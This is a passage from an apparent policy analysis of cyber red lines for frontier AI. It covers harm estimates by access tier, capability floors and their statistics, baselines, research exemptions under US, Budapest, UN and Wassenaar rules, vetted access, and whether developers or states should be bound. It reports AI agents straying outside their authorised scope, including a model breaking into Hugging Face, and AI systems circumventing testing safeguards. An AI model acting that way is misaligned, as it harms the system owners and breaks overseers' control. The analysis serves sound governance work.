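Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from the two lowest levels. The figures for levels 4 and 5 are tiny because Anterola and colleagues assume that Mythos gives elite hackers little help and that most newcomers who try such attacks fail. They published in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and an updated calculation would almost certainly produce higher figures for those levels.

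To compare ways of releasing a model, they multiply the added harm by a factor for how easily attackers could use it.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
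| The developer's staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted users rises with the attacker's skill, because few petty criminals would pass an identity check, but a state could pose as a legitimate company. Anterola and colleagues take their reference point of $1 billion a year from the American state laws. Staying below it would require safeguards to cut attackers' effective use to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access.

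Vetted access easily meets that target in the table, but only because of multipliers that the team guessed. The team presents the 1.5% as a figure for auditors to check, using data such as how often a false identity gets through. This is the most useful part of the model for setting a release line, because a regulator could use it to measure whether safeguards are adequate.

The model also leaves out defence. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing and similar crimes, for which companies already have automated defences. If AI helped defenders prevent half of that added harm, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Even if they prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion about public access holds on the team's assumptions. The exact totals are much less reliable, because the team chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that they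 would add up to $500 billion.

### The proposed floor

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on a set of absolute floors rather than on these dollar figures. A model would reach the first floor, and need stronger safeguards, once it could complete the whole of The Last Ones range with a budget of 100 million tokens. Higher floors would cover finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities, and intrusions into hardened targets. Crossing a floor would trigger safeguards and closer scrutiny, and the decision on release would come afterwards.

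GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both crossed the lowest floor in April, three months before the floor was published. GPT-5.5 did so with 2 completions in 10 attempts. At the time, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold. A shared floor would have given both companies the same duty.

A single lucky run could put a model over the floor. The team would try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower end above 2% would fix this for ten runs, because the model would need at least two successes.

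The floor and the dollar model can also give conflicting results. The team calculates that a publicly available model that never completed the range would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, nearly all of it through simple crimes. A red line at $1 billion of added harm would ban that model, but the lowest floor would allow it without extra safeguards. A treaty that used expected harm as its threshold could therefore prohibit ordinary chatbots because they write good phishing emails.

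### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

Jackson and colleagues would measure uplift with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones leading into it. Their case study is phishing, where a small network might link the quality of a message to whether the recipient clicks on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all phishing messages are of expert quality, and that 10% of recipients click on those and 2% click on the rest. The overall click rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%, or 6%. If tests of a new model suggest that 90% of messages will soon be of expert quality, the network's estimate rises to 9.2%. The network can also work backwards from a click. With the original 50% share, the probability that a clicked message was of expert quality is 5/6, or 83%.

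A full network would have many more variables, such as the attacker's skill, the cost of an attack and the victim's defences. The method suits a field with little data because analysts can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and can count an expert's estimate as equivalent to a certain number of real observations. They can also use a network to find which advance in AI would raise the risk most, or which defence would lower it most.

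Jackson and colleagues acknowledge serious limits. Data on AI-assisted attacks is scarce, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Analysts have to keep revising both the network's structure and its numbers. No record of intolerable AI disasters exists to test the network against, and even an accurate network can't determine how much risk a society should accept.

Rival governments would also have to agree on dozens of probabilities before they could agree on a result. Specialists haven't settled on a method either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare Bayesian networks with estimates based on attack scenarios, and reports no consensus on the state of the art. For now, a Bayesian network would be more useful as a tool for the scientists who advise negotiators than as part of a treaty's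 text.

### When the baseline moves

The main objection to relative thresholds is that AI itself can raise the baseline. Suppose a rule forbids any model that makes finding a zero-day at least ten times cheaper than it already is, and three developers release models one after another. The prices in this example are invented.

| | Cost of one zero-day | Cheaper than with the best earlier model | Cheaper than without AI |
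|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $1,000,000 | – | – |
| Model A | $250,000 | 4 times | 4 times |
| Model B | $62,500 | 4 times | 16 times |
| Model C | $15,625 | 4 times | 64 times |

None of the three models crosses the red line if the baseline includes rivals' models, even though zero-days end up 64 times cheaper. Model B does cross it when compared with a world without AI.

Amazon's wording allows this problem, because "publicly available research or tools" can include last year's AI models. Google's threshold avoids it by using a baseline without generative AI. But Google may consider rivals' models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under its framework, if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Model C would therefore cross Google's threshold, but Google could still release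 it because Model B was already public.

Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so outsiders have no fixed standard against which to notice a decline.

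Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for a company deciding alone. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects few people. Anthropic uses a related argument to explain why it no longer promises to keep its models' risk acceptable regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. But the comparison fails as a rule for all developers, because one careless release would justify releasing every later model that was equally capable.

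### Fixing the baseline at a date

The obvious remedy is to fix the baseline at a set date, as developers already do for biological weapons. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Anterola and colleagues also recommend a fixed reference period for a threshold on how fast AI research is speeding up. If developers kept recalculating the normal pace from recent years, a steady acceleration would never look unusual.

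A fixed date would stop the drift in the table, but it would make uplift harder to measure. Testers could give one group of novices the tools of 2023 and another group a new model, then have both attack the same network. If the network had current software, patches would block many of the 2023 exploits, and the model would look more helpful than it is. If the network had 2023 software, the test would ignore improvements in defence since then. Testers would also struggle to find novices who had learned nothing from AI in the meantime.

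The choice of date would also be political. A baseline of December 2026 would include the Astra models, and countries whose companies lead in AI would have a reason to ask for a late date.

Once free models pass the fixed baseline by the forbidden amount, every new model of similar ability also crosses the line, including those that give attackers nothing new. The relative threshold then works like an absolute one, since it prohibits a set level of ability. That is an acceptable result for a red line, but drafters who want it could specify the level directly and avoid having to reconstruct what attackers had at the baseline date.

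### How absolute thresholds age

Absolute thresholds go out of date for a different reason. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that new vulnerabilities keep appearing while old ones get patched, so a capability that counts as advanced today may later be ordinary. AISI's ranges became outdated in this way within months. A threshold that every new frontier model crosses no longer helps a regulator decide which models need the most attention.

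A red line defined by a fixed feat also stays the same when defences improve. Imagine an agent that can break into 30 of 100 hospitals. The hospitals then use AI to find and fix their flaws, and a year later the same agent can break into only 3. The rule still bans it because it can still perform the forbidden feat on the old test network. Google expects defenders to adapt somewhat in this way, and it recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models that cross its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence could limit the damage.

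Some absolute wordings adjust as defences improve. Meta refers to a "fully patched" network and "current" popular software, and OpenAI uses the word "hardened", all of which describe targets that become harder to attack over time. But somebody has to decide each year what a fully patched or hardened network looks like.

A red line set at a very impressive feat can also miss the most common harm. If Anterola and colleagues are even roughly right about where the added losses fall, a red line at attacks on hardened networks would exclude most of those losses. That is reasonable for a rule about catastrophes, but its supporters shouldn't promise that it will reduce everyday cybercrime.

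### Which kind suits a treaty

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the idea of red lines partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than manageable. Those treaties apply to a new nerve agent whether or not it is worse than what armies already have, and an absolute threshold works the same way. A limit on expected harm is a form of risk management, because it permits a small chance of an enormous disaster as long as the average harm stays low enough.

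A relative threshold would also have to specify which attacker it applies to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 10%. It raises a state hacking unit's chance only from 60% to 70%, but lets the unit make 5,000 attempts a year instead of 50. Under a rule based on success rates, the uplift would be a hundredfold for the novice and almost nothing for the state, although the state's successful intrusions would rise from 30 a year to 3,500.

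Governments could probably agree on a baseline for novices, because researchers can recruit some and test them, but they are very unlikely to agree on one for states. A government could not show how much a model helps its hackers without revealing what they can already do. Governments would also disagree about whether the uplift was bad. A small country might welcome a model that brought its cyber forces closer to those of the United States or China, while those two countries might see that as the greatest danger.

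An absolute threshold does not require either side to disclose its own abilities, because both can watch the same model attack the same range and see whether it succeeds. For a treaty, this advantage outweighs the problem of the range becoming outdated, which the parties can reduce by replacing the range on a fixed schedule.

The new range should have the defences that hospitals or power companies typically use, not the best available. Otherwise a model might pass the test because it couldn't breach a well-defended bank, even though it could still disable most hospitals. The old range should stay in force until the parties approve its successor, so that no government can suspend the rule by blocking an update.

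Relative measurements would still help with narrower decisions. Before choosing a feat to define the red line, scientists could test how much a model able to perform it helps novices, and leave out feats that free software already makes easy. Regulators could compare a new model with existing open-weight models to judge whether delaying its release would achieve anything. Because comparisons with recent models can miss a gradual increase in danger, regulators should also publish an estimate, even a rough one, of how much more all the available models together help attackers than a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023.

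## Exempting security research by authorisation

An AI system that breaks into a hardened network crosses most absolute thresholds, but security researchers do the same thing as part of their job. They scan networks for outdated software and write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. In a penetration test, a client pays them to attack its live systems. They look for a way in, collect passwords, move between machines and write a report on what to fix. Until the report arrives, the client's security team may be unable to tell the test from a ransomware attack.

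A company that runs a bug bounty authorises anyone to attack a published list of its systems, called the scope, and pays for the flaws people report. When the US Department of Defense tried this in 2016, more than 1,400 people registered and found 138 valid flaws. AI agents now do this work too. In June 2025 an agent from the start-up XBOW reached the top of the American ranking on the bounty platform HackerOne, with human staff checking its findings before submitting them.

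The law separates security testers from criminals mainly by authorisation, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it. Neither the Beijing sentence nor the cyber example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* mentions permission, although the word "uncontrolled" in the *Global Call* example leaves some room for research.

### Permission in American law

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The act covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, in practice almost any computer online. It doesn't define "without authorization". Someone exceeds authorised access by using a valid login to obtain or alter information that they have no right to obtain or alter.

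In June 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used a valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded authorized access. SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* summarises the holding, under which a user must obtain information from areas of the computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, and a bad motive alone is not enough.

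A red line that exempted all authorised access would therefore permit too much. Suppose a hospital gives an agent an administrator's login to test its network, and the agent wipes the patient records. The exemption would apply because the agent had permission to enter. The American act covers this with a separate offence of intentionally causing damage without authorisation, which can apply even to someone with a valid login. A treaty could likewise require the owner's permission for both entry and any damage.

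Since May 2022, federal prosecutors have had instructions not to charge good-faith security research. The guidance, in the US Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, sets three conditions:

- the researcher accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith;
- the researcher plans the work so as to avoid harming anyone;
- the results serve primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

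None of these conditions requires the owner's permission, so the policy can protect uninvited research. It doesn't protect people who look for flaws to extort the owner. The US Department of Justice's press release on the policy, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, warns that claiming to do research is "not a free pass".

The policy only guides prosecutors, and a defendant can't rely on it in court. Companies can still sue under the act, for example if an intrusion costs them at least $5,000 in a year. The act counts the cost of responding as a loss, so a thorough investigation of a harmless intrusion might be enough to reach that threshold. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* adds that researchers could still face penalties under state or foreign law, and that criminals may pose as researchers. The operators of GTG-1002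 posed as researchers.

### Two cybercrime treaties

The Convention on Cybercrime, often called the Budapest Convention, prohibits access "without right". It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026). Under its official Explanatory Report, printed with the treaty in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), a test the owner has authorised is lawful even if it seriously disrupts the system. Opening a public web page is also lawful, because the site's owner has implicitly agreed to visits.

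Some countries opposed a broad offence of unauthorised access, partly because uninvited hackers had sometimes found weaknesses that needed fixing. The drafters let each country add conditions, such as dishonest intent, but did not require any.

Article 6, on hacking tools, addresses a problem that the drafters of a red line also face. A ban on tools designed exclusively for crime would almost never apply, because prosecutors could rarely prove that a tool had no other use. A ban on every tool that criminals might use would cover a lot of legitimate software, leaving only the user's intent to distinguish criminal from lawful use. The drafters chose to cover tools "designed or adapted primarily" for crime and to require criminal intent. Article 6(2) explicitly excludes tools for "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

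The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, closely follows this wording. Its official text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), also prohibits access "without right" and lets countries require dishonest or criminal intent. Article 11 repeats the exclusion for testing tools.

Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, argues in CyberScoop's *The UN cybercrime convention threatens security research* that the convention doesn't distinguish criminals from researchers who want to improve security but lack explicit permission. The convention encourages governments to recognise researchers' contributions, but doesn't ask them to give researchers legal protection. Cohen fears that countries with less developed cybercrime laws will copy the text as it stands, and that authoritarian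 governments will use it to justify suppressing researchers.

Cohen includes penetration tests among the activities at risk, but their risk is smaller because the client authorises the tester's access. The criticism is strongest for uninvited research, which the convention leaves to national law. Azerbaijan, for example, will punish access only if the intruder breaks through security measures to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Even this wording might cover a researcher who copies a few records to prove a flaw exists.

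The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it. The United States has not signed, and the deadline is 31 December, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. A UN meeting in January will consider negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty. In principle a protocol could protect researchers, but Propp sees the meeting as an opportunity for Russia to advance its efforts to control information.

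### National protection for uninvited research

Belgium and Portugal protect some uninvited research by law. Since February 2023, Belgian law has allowed people to look for flaws in Belgian organisations' systems without permission, provided they do not intend to harm or defraud anyone and do only what is necessary to find the flaw. They must report any flaw promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and may publish it only with the centre's agreement.

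Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers may not seek any profit beyond their normal pay and must delete the data they obtained within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed. The law also rules out specific methods, including phishing, malware, stealing passwords and flooding a service with traffic.

Reform has been slower in Germany and Britain. Germany's justice ministry published a draft exemption in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed that month and the draft lapsed. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty. In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers, which the Computer Misuse Act lacked.

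These conditions suit a person who finds one flaw. An AI agent could search thousands of organisations overnight, and its operator would then have to send each of them a prompt and accurate report. The backlog in Project Glasswing suggests that many recipients couldn't keep up. A treaty that borrowed the Belgian conditions would also need to limit an agent's search to the number of systems its operator can properly report on. Portugal's list of forbidden methods would be especially useful for AI because an operator can build it into an agent's settings, unlike a requirement to act in good faith.

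### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Export controls apply to software before anyone uses it, so their drafters can't rely on the target's permission to exempt research. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added controls aimed at companies, such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team, that sold spying software to repressive governments.

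The members defined "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or changes a program's normal path of execution so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied to the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge for developing it, but not to the software itself.

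Many exploits, including those that researchers write to demonstrate a flaw, make a program run instructions supplied from outside. A researcher who emailed a foreign software maker an explanation of how to exploit its product might therefore have needed an export licence. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls. It received more than 200 comments, many highly critical, and never adopted that version. The same year HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because moving exploits across borders was legally difficult.

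In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to a cyber incident. They also exempted certain update software that works only with the permission of the system's owner or operator. The American version of the revised controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

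Wassenaar's 2017 exemptions work because they describe a specific exchange, such as a researcher telling a maintainer about a flaw. Drafters of an AI red line could copy them for exploits and vulnerability reports. But the exemptions wouldn't help with open weights, because publishing a model gives maintainers and criminals the same ability at the same time. Drafters should also test their wording on ordinary research before adopting it, since Wassenaar's members took four years to correct theirs.

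### Two identical models

Suppose a penetration-testing firm and a ransomware gang have copies of the same agent, with the same weights and tools, but only the firm has its targets' permission. A test on a cyber range would give the same result for both copies, because permission depends on who is using the agent and against whom. A red line on conduct can take permission into account, since every attack has a target whose owner either agreed or didn't, but a red line on capability can't, because a model has no particular target until someone uses it.

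A developer could try to build the distinction into the agent. Before attacking a network, the agent would look for a signed notice from the owner, much as website owners prove they control a domain to get a security certificate. The agent would then refuse anyone who merely claimed to be a tester.

The check could work fairly well for a model on the developer's own servers. But anyone who downloaded an open-weight version could remove it, and an intruder who already controlled part of a network might be able to forge the notice. Whether the check makes a system unable to carry out unauthorised attacks also depends on whether the rule counts safeguards as part of the system.

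### Checking the user

Developers have mostly checked the user rather than the target. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the restrictions on its generally available models for approved security professionals. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with identity checks for individuals and a way for companies to request access for whole teams. Anthropic has been more selective about access to Mythos Preview, as has OpenAI about the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests.

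The London statement's recommendation on early access refers to "validated defenders" in the English text published by Tsinghua AIR, but doesn't specify who should validate them. Developers currently set the criteria and decide who gets access, and rejected applicants have no general right to it.

Employees of established security companies are likely to qualify most easily. Students, hobbyists and volunteers who maintain open-source software find many flaws, but they may have no employer to vouch for them. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from its services, so a Chinese security firm can't qualify, however honest it is. China is unlikely to accept a research exemption that depends on which customers American companies accept.

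An identity check also can't establish what someone will do. If, hypothetically, a developer approved 200,000 users and one in a thousand intended to misuse the model, 200 attackers would have access, so developers also need to monitor approved users. Monitoring creates its own risk, because the record of a penetration test describes the client's weaknesses, and thieves could steal it from the developer. The London signatories ask for privacy safeguards alongside monitoring, and these should include limits on how long developers keep such records.

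Governments could set common criteria and hear appeals, while developers carry out the checks. If each government certified the defenders in its own country, Chinese hospitals and small Belgian security firms could qualify on equal terms. But a government could certify its own intelligence service as a defender, so other countries would want a way to challenge its choices.

### Five test cases

The table shows how each type of line applies to five cases, assuming that the agents are capable enough to cross the threshold and that the conduct line exempts attacks the target's owner has agreed to.

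| Case | Capability line | Release line | Conduct line |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI penetration tester stays within its scope | Forbidden | Allowed if the supplier applied the required safeguards | Allowed |
| The same agent strays outside its scope | Forbidden | No new breach, since nobody has released anything | Forbidden, unless the rule requires intent |
| A research project scans the whole internet uninvited | Allowed if the scanner can't attack | Allowed if the scanner can't attack | Allowed until the scanner enters a system |
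| A university publishes an attack agent | Forbidden | Forbidden without safeguards | Allowed |
| A state agency authorises its own attack | Forbidden | Not covered if the agency built the agent and kept it in-house | Forbidden |

A penetration tester's contract normally lists the permitted systems, the dates and the methods to avoid. The client may not have the right to authorise testing of every system listed, though. A hospital can permit an attack on its own servers, but usually not on those of its cloud provider or blood-testing laboratory. The American charging policy refers to permission from someone "with the authority to grant such authorization". An operator should therefore establish who controls each system before the agent starts.

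An agent can still go outside its scope, as OpenAI's model did when it broke into Hugging Face. The American policy then has the same weakness as the British offence, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. An operator who went home after starting the agent may not have been aware of them.

A red line that also covered carelessness would apply to such operators. It should be more lenient with an operator who immediately stops the agent and reports the mistake than with one who lets it continue, because otherwise testers would have a reason to hide their mistakes.

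It is impossible to get every owner's permission to scan the whole internet. ZMap, a tool that researchers at the University of Michigan released in 2013, can contact nearly all of the 3.7 billion public IPv4 addresses in under 45 minutes. Such scans help defenders find unpatched machines. The Explanatory Report to the Budapest Convention defines access as entering a system, and excludes sending it an email or a file. By analogy, checking whether a machine answers isn't access unless the researcher also logs in.

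In 2012, an anonymous researcher took over about 420,000 poorly protected devices and used them to scan the rest of the internet. The results were useful and the scan did little apparent harm, but the researcher had broken into each device. An AI agent trying to confirm that a flaw is real could do the same in seconds. An exemption for scanning should therefore not cover submitting a password or running code on someone else's machine.

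A university that publishes an attack agent hasn't attacked anyone, and it usually wouldn't be liable under Article 6 of the Budapest Convention because it doesn't intend a crime. A red line on release would be stricter. The danger depends on what the published code adds to models people can already download, and Booz Allen's result with Sonnet 5 suggests that attack software can add a lot.

The university could pair its code with the best open-weight model and test them together on the range the treaty specifies. If the combined system completed the range, the university could publish its findings but share the code only with other laboratories. Fewer scientists could then check the work, and those outside well-known institutions would probably have the most trouble getting access.

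Governments have given themselves considerable freedom to hack. The American act does not prohibit "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American police and intelligence agencies. The Explanatory Report to the Budapest Convention also leaves room for a government to act under lawful authority to protect national security. An American agency's hack of a Chinese power company could therefore be legal under American law and a crime under Chinese law.

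If a treaty exempted "authorised" attacks without specifying whose permission counts, every government could authorise itself, and the red line would bind only private actors. The treaty should require permission from the owner or operator of the target. It would also need a narrow exception for police acting under a court order in their own country. In April 2021, for example, the FBI used a warrant to remove hackers' back doors from hundreds of American computers without first asking the owners.

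### Which lines spare research

A capability line would also cover research systems unless it exempted particular holders. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar exemption, which lets each member state keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A government could likewise license a laboratory to keep a capable agent. But this would be harder to enforce than a limit on chemicals, which inspectors can weigh, because a laboratory can copy a model in minutes. Security companies and hospitals would also want licences, and the more licences a government granted, the more the ban would become a system for controlling access, like a release line.

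A conduct line can spare commissioned research by exempting attacks that the target's owner has agreed to. Uninvited research needs a separate exemption, and the Belgian and Portuguese conditions are a good starting point. A high severity threshold, such as $1 billion in losses, would make that exemption less important, because a researcher who reads one file and reports the flaw causes far less damage than that. The exemption would matter much more in a rule without a threshold, such as "No breaking into computer systems".

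A release line spares researchers who can get verified access, but it delays or excludes the rest. How much this hinders their work depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of the freely available ones and how long the restrictions last. To show whether the checks are fair, developers could publish how many applicants they reject, from which countries and for what reasons, and how many approved users they later catch attacking someone.

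## Who is bound, developers or states

An AI agent that conducts a cyberattack autonomously has a developer who trained it and an operator who deployed it, both under some government's authority. A red line could forbid companies to build or release such agents, forbid states to attack with them, or require states to regulate the companies on their territory. International law rarely places duties directly on companies, so a rule for developers usually takes the form of a national law, a contract or a voluntary promise.

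### The case for binding developers

The few companies that can train a frontier model decide how to test it, who may use it and when to withdraw it. The IDAIS participants in Beijing put "the onus" on these developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a red line. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

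The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. Suppose a model fails all 100 of its attempts to break into a cyber range. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The developer can release the model if a regulator has to prove it is dangerous, but must keep testing if the developer has to prove it is safe.

A developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show that a system's success rate is below 0.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, so 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. A frontier developer can afford this, but a university probably can't. A treaty that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore has to specify how much evidence is enough.

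The accidents of 2026 strengthen the case for binding developers. In September, national leaders called for mandatory testing, partly because AI systems had been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the Hugging Face break-in, only the developer could have prevented the harm, because it had not yet released the model to anyone.

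### What six companies have promised

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI accepted some duties of this kind on 29 September 2026, when their leaders signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

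Monitoring under the accord should include cybersecurity risks, but the accord sets no limit on cyber capability. A company could find that its model can disable a power grid, report this to its board and release the model anyway. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". This provision would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not an attack that a customer ordered.

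Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies have until the end of December to hire their auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN adds, in *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), that the companies will publish a road map of technical controls, including for cybersecurity, by the end of the year. If the companies agree on a capability limit, the road map might include it. No Chinese developer has signed the accord.

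### A developer's limit and a government's demand

A developer's limits are hardest to maintain when the customer is a government. Anthropic's terms for national security work barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on a court opinion, describes what followed.

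In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

American courts have disagreed about whether it was legal to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found a designation under one law to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026), the majority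 took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It argues that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that a rehearing was likely, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

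The dispute is only indirect evidence because it was not about cyberattacks, but a developer that refused to help the Pentagon search Chinese power grids for flaws would probably be in a similar position. Its refusal would restrict only its own model, so the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. Refusing can also be expensive, as Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars.

The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument that voters can replace a government that sets bad limits on its armed forces, but not a supplier's board. Getto (2026) argues in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that the limits should come from law, not from unilateral decisions by either the Pentagon or Silicon Valley. If Congress wrote the red line into American law, the Pentagon's preferred contract term, "any lawful use", would no longer include attacks that cross it, and developers wouldn't have to defend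 the limit by themselves.

### The case for binding states, and their exemptions

States run the most capable cyber operations. Few criminal groups have shown anything like the skill behind Stuxnet. State operations can also spread widely. WannaCry, a 2017 worm that Britain and the United States blamed on North Korea, hit more than 200,000 systems in 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven state operations, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, and found that hardly any had led to legal consequences or compensation, even though technical evidence of who was responsible was comparatively strong.

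A rule that bound only states would not cover criminals, such as the gang that disabled Change Healthcare. But many AI rules exempt some or all of what states do for defence and national security. The table gives the exemptions in the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, and California's SB 53.

| Text | What it exempts | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|
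| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems for use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity | Systems that also have civilian uses |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | "Matters relating to national defence"; parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests | Other government uses of AI; exempt national security activities must still comply with international law |
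| SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk | "Lawful activity of the federal government" | Unlawful federal activity and anything foreign governments do |

The EU act exempts a private contractor that builds a hacking agent only for an intelligence service. If the contractor also sells the agent to banks for testing their defences, that version has to comply. The Council of Europe convention lets a government choose whether to apply the rules to its intelligence agencies, but does not cover the defence work of its armed forces.

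SB 53's exclusion affects only which risks a developer must assess. The developer would have to consider whether Russian intelligence might use its model to cause a disaster in America, but not whether a lawful American operation might cause one in Russia. A red line that borrowed any of these exemptions would probably not cover a future state cyberattack like Stuxnet.

### Responsibility for a target the machine chose

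International law gives a government little support for blaming the machine if a military unit's AI agent picks a hospital as a target when no officer had mentioned it. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of the state. A military cyber command is a state organ, so Nayak and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine chose the target. Article 7 adds that the state remains responsible even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

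The rules for proxies are much more demanding. If a criminal gang carries out the attack, the victim has to show under Article 8 that the gang acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States did not have "effective control" over the abuses committed by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, organised and equipped them, selected their targets and planned their operations.

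By that standard, a state might give a gang a hacking agent and a list of hospitals to attack without being responsible for the attacks. Supplying the agent could still be unlawful in itself, as arming the Contras was, and a treaty could remove any doubt by prohibiting it.

A state is legally responsible for an attack only if the attack was the state's act and broke a rule that binds the state. The UN's infrastructure norm is voluntary, but a binding red line would supply such a rule.

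### An escape condition in a model treaty

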